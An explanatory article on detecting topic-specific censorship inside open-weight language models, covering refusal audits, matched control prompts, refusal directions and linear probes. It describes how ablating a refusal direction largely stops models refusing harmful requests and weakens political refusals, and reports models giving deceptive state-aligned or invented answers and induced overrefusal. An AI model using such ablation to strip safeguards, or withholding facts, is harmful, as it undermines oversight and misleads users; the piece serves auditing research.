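# Finding topic-specific suppression inside open-weight language models

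## What is topic-specific suppression, and how does it show in a model's answers?

Topic-specific suppression is trained behaviour in which a language model withholds or distorts information it has learned about a narrow set of topics, while answering comparable questions normally. The best-known examples are chatbots from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and other Chinese companies. They explain most of world history at length, but many of them refuse or answer vaguely when a user asks about the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang or the spiritual movement Falun Gong. Several of these companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and inspect its workings. Because the suppression is also a known behaviour,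 these models are an unusually good test case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it produces an answer.

Suppose a user asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. An accurate answer reports that the army fired on demonstrators in the city and killed hundreds of people or more. A model might instead refuse openly, usually with an apology, or deflect, which means avoiding the question without declining it, for instance by suggesting a more cheerful subject. It might also give a state-aligned answer, which replaces the established facts with the government's account. This is harder to spot because it is as fluent and confident as any other answer.

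Suppose the user asks the same model about Kent State, the university in Ohio where National Guard soldiers shot dead four students during a protest in 1970. This question is a matched control prompt because it has the same form and a similar subject, but doesn't involve anything the Chinese state censors. If the model describes Kent State frankly but answers vaguely about Tiananmen, a general tendency to avoid protests or state violence can't be the reason.

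Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, built a test set from pairs like this one and found models that gave each kind of reply. Human raters read 128 Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions, 32 from each of four small open-weight models. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately 88% of the time and refused 12% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B used a propaganda framing in 94% of its answers. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 78%, and about a third of its answers contained wrong facts. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded (59%). The categories overlap, and the Chinese set holds only 16 distinct prompts, so the percentages are rough. Two raters agreed perfectly on which answers were refusals and fairly well on propaganda, but only modestly on evasion (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

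### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. A stack of layers revises these lists one layer at a time, partly by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

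In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow of length one. Much of interpretability relies on the observation that some directions correspond to things people can name, such as the mood or subject of a sentence. A simple way to find a candidate direction is to record the hidden states while the model reads a batch of sensitive questions, record them again for the matched controls, and subtract the controls' average from the sensitive questions' average. The difference points from the ordinary questions towards the sensitive ones. Researchers with access to the weights, called white-box access, can then measure how far a new question lies along that direction, or shift the hidden states along it and see whether the answers change. All the behavioural evidence below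 requires only black-box access, which means being able to send questions to a model and read its replies.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and picks up facts as it does so. The result, a base model, continues text but doesn't behave like an assistant. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards to shape how the model answers questions and what it refuses. Frank interprets the evidence to mean that post-training leaves the knowledge of censored topics in place and adds a learned policy about when to express it. If so, the policy is stored in the weights, and every copy of the model includes it.

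### What else could produce the same answer

A false or missing answer about a censored topic doesn't by itself show suppression, because the model may never have learned the truth. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) that after decades of censorship, some kinds of events, especially protests, are largely absent from Chinese-language text online. A model trained heavily on such text could lack information about them.

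Asking a model the same question many times gives the best behavioural evidence that its false answers don't come from ignorance. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The models usually gave false answers about subjects such as the Uyghurs but occasionally answered the same question correctly. Guessing is a poor explanation for getting specific, documented facts right, so the models must contain the knowledge. Ignorance remains possible for questions that a model never answers correctly. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered correctly when they built their test.

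Slant can also enter in pretraining. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *State media control influences large language models* that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English, and linked this to state-coordinated media in the training text. A model can therefore repeat a government's position because that position appeared very often in its training text, even if no developer trained it to hide anything. From the outside, such an answer looks the same as one that post-training introduced.

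General caution about politics is easier to rule out, since matched controls account for most of it. Varying the wording of a question also helps, because it can show whether a model is reacting to provocative language or to the topic itself. In Frank's tests, Phi-4-mini refused only provocative framings, such as a prompt calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, while Chinese models refused the plain question of what happened at Tiananmen Square.

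Finally, the suppression may come from separate software that a company runs around the model, which blocks questions on the way in or deletes answers on the way out. Pan and Xu came across this on Baidu's Ernie Bot, where certain prompts brought up a suggestion to change the topic, after which the previous conversation vanished from the chat history. One way to distinguish the software's effects from the model's is to compare the company's service with the downloadable model. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* tried an early version of this in 2024, putting political questions to four Chinese chatbots both on their home platforms and on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site with less censorship. Running the weights on one's own machine is a cleaner test because it removes the host's filter, so any remaining suppression must come from the model.

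### Why the evidence is mostly Chinese

China's rules give developers a strong reason to suppress particular topics. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, among much else. According to Pan and Xu's summary, the Measures also require providers to pass a security assessment before launch and to prevent illegal content "through screening and retraining of models". Retraining changes a model's weights, while screening can be done with a filter. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

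The Measures are aimed at services for the public in mainland China. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* exempts companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to that public. A user abroad who downloads a Chinese model can still receive a restriction written for a domestic chatbot if the developer trained it into the weights. A more detailed national standard on safety requirements took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) and considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

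These topics are also practical to study because the facts that Chinese models suppress are publicly known elsewhere, so anyone can check whether a reply about Tiananmen is true. If a developer had a private rule about some obscure subject, an auditor would have no public record to check answers against and might not think to ask about the subject. Few cases are known from models made outside China, although researchers have found a copyright refusal in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Nearly everything known about the inner workings of topic-specific suppression therefore concerns Chinese politics, and it may not carry over to other subjects.

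Whether a restriction counts as censorship or safety depends partly on the observer's political views. A draft Chinese standard for annotating training data, which CSET also translated, defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm. A test's scoring can also reflect the opposing view. Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's status. Under the scoring scheme described in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), an answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan), and it fails immediately if it uses phrases such as "One China principle". Meta's Llama 3.3 70B passed nine out of ten questions in both languages and still received an overall fail. An examiner in Beijing would reverse many of these marks.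 Tiananmen is therefore a better test topic than Taiwan's status, because the killings are a matter of record even if people disagree about whether a model ought to discuss them.

### Counting refusals

Pan and Xu provide the broadest published comparison of how Chinese and foreign models answer factual questions on Chinese politics. They put 145 questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2). The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Every question listed in their supporting information has the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, and asked most models in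 both Chinese and English.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Democratic movements and ethnic issues drew the most refusals from BaiChuan, while questions about leaders and policies drew few.

A model that refuses less often does not necessarily leave users better informed. Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that lacked the key components of a correct reply. DeepSeek had the highest rate, around 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that comparison. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had a rate of about 8%.

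Some of these inaccurate answers disputed the premise of the question. One model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out essential information. One description of Chinese internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall and referred to managing the internet in accordance with the law. Others were confabulations, fluent answers with invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as "a Japanese scientist" known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

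Pan and Xu classed 30 of the questions as less sensitive, on subjects such as Deng Xiaoping, the law against domestic violence and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was considerably smaller on these. That counts against the idea that the Chinese models are just weaker or more timid. But the 30 questions aren't matched controls. Deng Xiaoping is much better documented than a 2009 riot in the town of Shishou, and the method counted short replies containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, so the totals may include some honest ignorance as well as suppression. Most of the models also date from 2023, and Pan and Xu reached them through their developers' interfaces, where a filter may have affected the answers. They say the study doesn't establish regulation as the cause.

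In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used much tighter controls. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition about pension reform. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, that differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. They tested ten models on all 72 requests in each setting.

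| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

*Share of English-language requests that the models explicitly refused, from Liu and colleagues.*

Changing the place names shifted the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, offered a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for the same petition in Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels. The results for invented towns show that merely naming a place does not trigger the refusal. The American models also had a gap, at a much lower level, so sensitivity to China as a setting is not unique to models from Chinese developers.

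Comparisons between countries were less robust than comparisons within a model. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models show more reluctance than American ones on political requests, after adjusting for their reluctance on other harmful requests. They estimated a difference of 18.4 points, but shuffling the country labels produced one at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. With so few models from each country, the result depends heavily on which ones are included.

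A suppressed "topic" can also be a kind of activity in a particular country, which a list of banned names would not capture. The four Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising other people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed or researched an opinion. The difference persisted when the activity supported the government.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these deflections, as well as the shift towards state-aligned answers that Frank reports in newer Qwen models. The experiment's requests ask for help rather than facts, so a refusal doesn't show that a model is hiding knowledge. Most of the models also ran on their developers' or hosts' systems, and Liu and colleagues counted a block by the platform as a refusal.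 They say their design can't separate restrictions in the weights from restrictions in the surrounding software.

### Paired prompts, and how many are enough

Frank's prompt sets were made for studying models' internals, where closely matched controls are especially important. If sensitive questions differ from ordinary ones in length, tone or subject, the difference between the model's average activations on the two will reflect that too. One set has 24 questions on Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, COVID and the Party leadership, each with a control on an uncensored topic. A larger set has 32 sensitive prompts on eight topics, worded at four levels from neutral to provocative, each with a Western parallel in the same form. Tiananmen is paired with Kent State, Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent, and Tibet with Western Sahara. Another 16 prompts are in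 Chinese and cover the two most provocative levels.

The paired events are never truly equivalent. For example, four people died in Ohio and hundreds in Beijing. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts in the larger set neutrally, so the wording alone doesn't force a model to evade. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the sensitive prompt and answered the parallel one. Frank left the other three pairs out of the comparisons.

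Frank then used the 32 pairs to screen 46 models from 28 developers through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models. For each model, Frank measured the gap between how often it censored the sensitive prompts and how often it censored the parallels. Eight models returned too many errors to use. Of the remaining 38, four had gaps above 20 percentage points: Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at 74 points each, Amazon's Nova at 38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Another four had gaps between 10 and 20 points. Twenty-nine were within 10 points of zero, including every GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok model in the screen. The last model censored the parallels more often than the sensitive prompts, by 10 points. Frank suggests that Nova's training data might explain its result but does not test this.

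An earlier run of the screen with only eight prompts had given a very different picture.

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 | +74 |

*Gaps in percentage points, from Frank.*

The small sample explains part of the swings. One changed answer moves the rate by 12.5 points with eight prompts, but by only about 3 points with 32. Frank attributes the swings to this kind of noise, but it can't fully explain them. A gap of 88 points means a difference of seven answers out of eight. If those eight pairs were among the later 32 and Kimi-K2 had answered them the same way again, the other 24 pairs would have had to lean in the opposite direction to bring the gap down to 9. More likely, the eight prompts were unrepresentative, or the hosted models answered differently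 on another occasion. Larger samples reduce random variation, but they don't correct for unrepresentative prompts or a service that changes between runs.

When Frank ran the downloaded weights of Qwen3-8B, the model openly refused only 12.5% of the sensitive prompts in English and 25% in Chinese. Unless the hosted copy behaved differently, the model's 74-point gap must therefore include much besides open refusal. Frank dropped several other hosted Qwen models because they returned errors, which Frank regards as consistent with a filter at the host. If so, the screen left out some of the most heavily restricted services because they were restricted, and only a test on downloaded weights could show how much of the restriction came from the models themselves.

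## Is there a separate internal direction for forbidden topics?

Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can record its hidden states while it processes a forbidden question and look for patterns that ordinary questions don't produce. Most of this work has looked for a direction in the hidden states, because researchers studying harmful requests had already found one that could turn a model's refusals on and off. If a model used that same direction to refuse questions about Tiananmen, its censorship would share a mechanism with its general safety training. A separate direction would give an auditor something specific to look for.

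### How to find a direction and remove it

The standard method is the difference in means, which subtracts the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for another. The hidden states come from the same layer and position in every prompt, usually near the end, after the model has processed the whole question. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector, r.

Suppose hidden states have three dimensions, and the average is (5, 3, 4) for refused prompts and (1, 1, 0) for answered ones. The difference is (4, 2, 4), which has length √(16 + 4 + 16) = 6. Dividing by that length gives r = (2, 1, 2)/3.

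A new prompt produces the state h = (3, 0, 3). We find how far h lies along r by multiplying the matching numbers and adding them up, which gives h·r = (3×2 + 0×1 + 3×2)/3 = 4. The same calculation gives 7 for the refused average and 1 for the answered average, so the new prompt is halfway between them along r.

Ablation removes that component:

h' = h − (h·r)r

Here h' = (3, 0, 3) − 4 × (2, 1, 2)/3 = (1/3, −4/3, 1/3). Its component along r is zero, and everything perpendicular to r is unchanged. Researchers often repeat the subtraction at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise add the component back. Steering instead adds a multiple of r to h to see whether the behaviour becomes stronger.

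Researchers compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them. For unit vectors, this is the same multiply-and-add calculation. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.

Subtracting average activations yields a direction for any two sets of prompts that differ, such as questions about cats and questions about dogs. Ablation and steering can show that a direction affects behaviour, but they don't settle what it represents.

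### From one refusal direction to several

The claim that refusal depends on one direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at many layers and token positions, which gave many candidate directions, and kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. When they ablated this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

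This suggested that a single direction controls refusal, but comparing harmful and harmless instructions doesn't establish what that direction represents. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful instructions and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal, or a mixture of the two.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at a model's mistakes, the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for these prompts clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. This gives one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal.

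Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues ended each instruction by asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They took the unchanged answer to mean that the model's judgement of harm had not changed.

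A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post summarising the paper, asked whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work fairly shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, half of the test is ambiguous, because a push towards the word "No" would look the same as an unchanged judgement. The switch to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem, so the evidence for a distinct harmfulness direction is the stronger part of the result.

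Other work found that refusal itself has more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions using gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train the models, rather than averages. They looked for vectors with three properties: adding the vector causes refusals, ablating it stops them, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless questions unchanged.

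In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. A cone is the set of all non-negative mixtures of a few perpendicular directions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. A difference in means therefore finds one of many directions that would work, and another researcher using different prompts could find a different one.

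These experiments all treated refusal of harmful requests as a single behaviour. Models also decline for other reasons, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. For each category, they used 32 benign prompts and 32 that a model should decline (or, in one category, tends to decline needlessly).

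In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and for harmless questions that sound dangerous were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. When Joad and colleagues recalculated the directions using new prompts from the same categories, similarity within a category averaged 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences between categories.

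With strong steering, Gemma refused nearly every prompt, including the benign ones, and the choice of direction hardly affected how often it refused. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since no direction can produce more than 100% refusals. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 38% to 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction.

The directions also changed how the model refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma explain that it was only an AI and couldn't act in the world. The direction for incomplete questions mostly made it say that it didn't understand. These differences were less consistent in Llama and Qwen.

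The categories separated more clearly when Joad and colleagues ablated a direction built from safety prompts. Gemma's safety refusals mostly disappeared, but it still declined 34% to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core, plus parts that depend on the reason for refusing.

A direction built from prompts about crime might reflect the subject of crime more than refusal. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilding the direction. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewritings shifted the refusal style slightly as intended, and two had no effect. The directions therefore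 carry some information about the reason for refusing, although the subject may still contribute.

None of the 11 categories is political censorship, but the results show that it is too simple to ask whether political refusal uses "the" refusal direction. Political refusal could share a core with other kinds of refusal and also have parts of its own.

### Comparing political questions with harmful requests

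Frank made this comparison in five open-weight models. Frank computed the political direction from the 24 sensitive questions and their matched controls, and the harmful-request direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is a useful addition because it almost never refuses political questions.

| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
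|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

*Cosine between the political direction and the harmful-request direction, from Frank.*

Outside GLM, most of the cosines are around 0.05 or lower. A cosine of 0.05 is roughly three times the typical size for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is 1/64, or about 0.016. This is because the squares of a unit vector's components add up to one, so in a random vector each square averages 1/4,096, and the typical component along any fixed direction is the square root of that.

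That comparison makes 0.05 look more meaningful than it is. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, so two directions computed from real prompts will overlap by chance more than two random ones. Frank estimated the uncertainty directly by resampling the prompts and recalculating the cosine. For Qwen3-8B, the cosine at one layer was 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. We can't tell from these data whether there is a slight overlap or none, but we can rule out a large one.

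GLM-4-9B seems to be the exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in an early layer. But when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of prompts, the cosine in that layer fell to 0.16 (interval −0.16 to 0.30). Frank suggests that GLM may reuse its harmful-request detection on narrow political topics but not on political content in general.

A simpler explanation is that the two sets of prompts produced different directions. If one direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the harmful-request direction and another has 0.16, the cosine between them can't be higher than about 0.51. GLM's political direction was also unstable. When Frank resampled the prompts behind it, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.55 to 0.80 with the original, compared with more than 0.95 from the middle layers of Qwen3-8B onwards. The 0.93 comes from one set of 24 questions in one part of GLM, so it is weak evidence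 about how Zhipu built the model.

### Why eight pairs gave the wrong answer

Frank first estimated the harmful-request direction from only eight pairs of prompts, and the results were badly off. For Yi, the eight pairs gave a cosine of 0.83, while a larger set gave 0.06. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the eight pairs gave 0.14 to 0.45, while the larger set never gave more than 0.06. In GLM, the eight pairs missed the early overlap, giving −0.11 instead of 0.93. The old and new estimates of the harmful-request direction had cosines of only 0.19 to 0.44 with each other.

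An average over eight prompts still depends heavily on details such as their subjects, length and phrasing. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so going from 8 to 120 reduces it by a factor of almost four. This error can create a high cosine because it is concentrated in the few directions along which prompts differ most, whereas error spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would pull the cosine towards zero. For example, eight prompts about violence and hacking might resemble questions about massacres and censorship for reasons unrelated to refusal.

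Chance alone is unlikely to explain the early results, which Frank describes as noise. When Frank drew random groups of eight pairs from the larger set, the 95% interval for Yi's cosine was about 0.10 wide, so a typical group would have given a cosine close to the larger set's value and far from 0.83. The original eight pairs were most likely unrepresentative, like the eight prompts in Frank's early behavioural screen.

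Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for such comparisons, but the political direction is based on 24 pairs. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not necessarily help, because a direction can be highly repeatable and still reflect a quirk of the pool the prompts came from. Joad and colleagues could reproduce each category's direction almost exactly from 32 prompts, because the new prompts came from the same pool as the old ones.

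### Moving a direction between models

Frank tested whether a censorship direction found in one model works in another. If a single direction worked in every model, auditors would only have to find it once. Frank took the political direction from Qwen3-8B and ablated it in GLM-4-9B, whose hidden states also have 4,096 dimensions. GLM refused 5 of 48 prompts before the ablation and 4 after it. The cosine similarity between the Qwen direction and GLM's own political direction was 0.004, well within the range expected for two random directions.

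The experiment doesn't support Frank's conclusion that the two models have learned independent representations of the same concept. Nothing in training ties the thousandth number in Qwen's hidden state to the thousandth number in GLM's, so the cosine would be near zero even if both models organised political topics in exactly the same way. A fair test would first use ordinary text to learn a mapping from one model's hidden states to the other's, and then translate the direction before applying it.

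Either way, the direction used in an audit has to come from the model being audited. The hidden states of DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini differ in length from those of Qwen3-8B, so a direction from Qwen3-8B can't even be subtracted from them.

### Perpendicular directions can share an effect

The near-zero cosine in Qwen3-8B suggests that political refusal and refusal of harmful requests are separate, but an ablation experiment on the same model is evidence against this. Frank ablated the harmful-request direction and asked questions about Tiananmen that the model had previously refused almost every time. Only 35% of the 48 replies were still refusals and another 23% were evasive, but none of the 48 was fully accurate. Frank describes this as removing political censorship, though "weakening" would be more accurate.

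The intervention was also cruder than the formula above, because Frank subtracted more than the full component along the direction, which reverses the component instead of setting it to zero. A change that large could disrupt a model in many ways, and 15% of the replies were incoherent. But general disruption probably isn't the whole explanation, because Frank found that ablating directions for sentiment or formality, or a random direction, changed Qwen3-8B's refusal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points on a different set of prompts. In DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini, Frank found no such interaction.

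In the worked example, a second direction, s = (1, −2, 0)/√5, is perpendicular to r. The original state (3, 0, 3) and the ablated state (1/3, −4/3, 1/3) both have a component of 3/√5 along s, so removing r doesn't change that component at the point of ablation. But the next layer applies non-linear operations to the altered state, and what it writes along s may depend on how much of r was there.

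Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the one from the difference in means, then ablated each in turn. Removing either one reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the hidden state's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately met it. Applying the same test to the political and harmful-request directions in Qwen3-8B would give much better evidence of whether they are independent than their cosine does.

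The results in Qwen3-8B may have a simpler explanation. Frank's political direction comes from comparing sensitive questions with matched controls, whether or not the model refused them, so it represents a type of question. That makes it more like Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction than their refusal direction. The harmful-request direction also comes from comparing types of question. A near-zero cosine between the two directions could mean only that the model doesn't represent a question about Tiananmen as a request for something dangerous. Both kinds of question could still lead to the same refusal process later in the computation, in which case disrupting that process would weaken both kinds of refusal.

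Yi shows that a topic direction can exist without suppression. The model refused none of Frank's political questions in English and about 6% in Chinese, yet its hidden states differ between sensitive questions and controls. Many of Frank's controls are also set outside China, so the political direction may partly represent the topic of China. Uncensored questions about China would be better controls.

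One could test directly whether refusal is shared across subjects by comparing refused and answered questions within each subject to get a direction, then comparing those directions. This requires a model that refuses only some of the political questions, and enough examples of both refusals and answers.

The test should also treat deflections and state-aligned answers separately from refusals, since each could have a direction of its own.

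Researchers could also test whether a model treats all its sensitive topics as one forbidden category by computing a direction for each topic and measuring the cosine similarity between the directions. However, subtracting the same neutral average from every topic makes the directions look alike, even if the topics have nothing in common.

Suppose the averages for two topics and for the neutral prompts each lie one unit from a common centre, in three perpendicular directions. Subtracting the neutral average from both topic averages gives a cosine of 0.5 between them, even though the topics are unrelated. If the neutral average lies three units from the centre instead, the cosine is 0.9. A high cosine could therefore result from unusual neutral prompts rather than a link between the topics.

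A shared baseline doesn't guarantee high cosines. In Joad and colleagues' experiment, 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts, yet many pairs had cosines well below 0.6. How much the shared baseline matters depends on the prompts. One check is to compute a direction for an uncensored topic, such as the Kent State shootings, using the same neutral average. If that direction is as close to the Tiananmen direction as the directions for other sensitive topics are, the similarity isn't specific to forbidden topics. Another check is to give each topic its own matched controls, so that the topics no longer share a baseline.

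## What does it prove if a probe can detect a forbidden topic?

A probe is a simple classifier that labels a prompt, for instance as sensitive or ordinary, from the model's hidden state. Unlike a direction, which describes how two groups of prompts differ on average, a probe classifies individual prompts, so researchers can report its accuracy. Even 100% accuracy can be almost no evidence that the model contains a detector for forbidden topics, depending on which prompts the researchers used for the test.

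### How a probe learns its labels

Frank trained linear probes on the same 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched controls used to find the political direction. For each question, Frank recorded the hidden state of the last token and labeled it 1 for sensitive or 0 for control. A linear probe scores a prompt by multiplying each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adding up the results. The prompt is classified as sensitive if its score is closer to 1 than to 0.

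Frank calculated the weights with ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is a table with a row for each of the 48 prompts and a column for each of the 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B's hidden state. The list y holds the 48 labels, w holds the weights, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, and Frank set it to 1.

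This penalty makes little difference when hidden states contain large numbers. Take a single prompt with the hidden state (3, 4) and the label 1. The formula gives w = (3, 4)/(3² + 4² + 1) = (3, 4)/26, so the prompt's score is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the hidden state were ten times as large, at (30, 40), the score would be about 0.9996.

### Why perfect accuracy is so easy to get

If three points on a sheet of paper, not all in a line, are each coloured red or blue, a straight line can always separate the two colours. With four points this can fail, for example when two opposite corners of a square are red and the other two are blue. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate 4,097 points under any labelling, barring special arrangements such as three points in a line.

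Frank's probe fitted 4,096 weights to only 48 prompts. With so many more weights than prompts, a linear probe can reproduce practically all of the roughly 281 trillion ways to label those prompts as sensitive or ordinary.

Unsurprisingly, then, Frank's probes reached 100% training accuracy (accuracy on the prompts they had learned from) in all nine models and at every layer tested. Probes trained to distinguish food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, with eight prompts on each subject, also reached 100%. Frank then shuffled the political labels at random 200 times and retrained the probe on Qwen3-8B. It still reached 100% from the third layer onwards.

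The food and technology result shows that perfect accuracy isn't special to politics. The shuffled labels show that it doesn't even require a real difference between the two groups.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised a similar problem in research on grammar. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags instead. A probe can only learn this control task by memorising which tag goes with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

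A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn meaningless tags almost as well. By the same calculation, the training accuracy of Frank's political probe has a selectivity of zero.

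### Testing the probe on an unseen topic

A better test uses prompts that the probe was not trained on. In cross-validation, researchers divide the prompts into groups called folds and test each fold with a probe trained on the others. With six folds, Frank got about 50% accuracy from shuffled labels, the same as guessing, and between 73% and 100% from the real labels, depending on the model.

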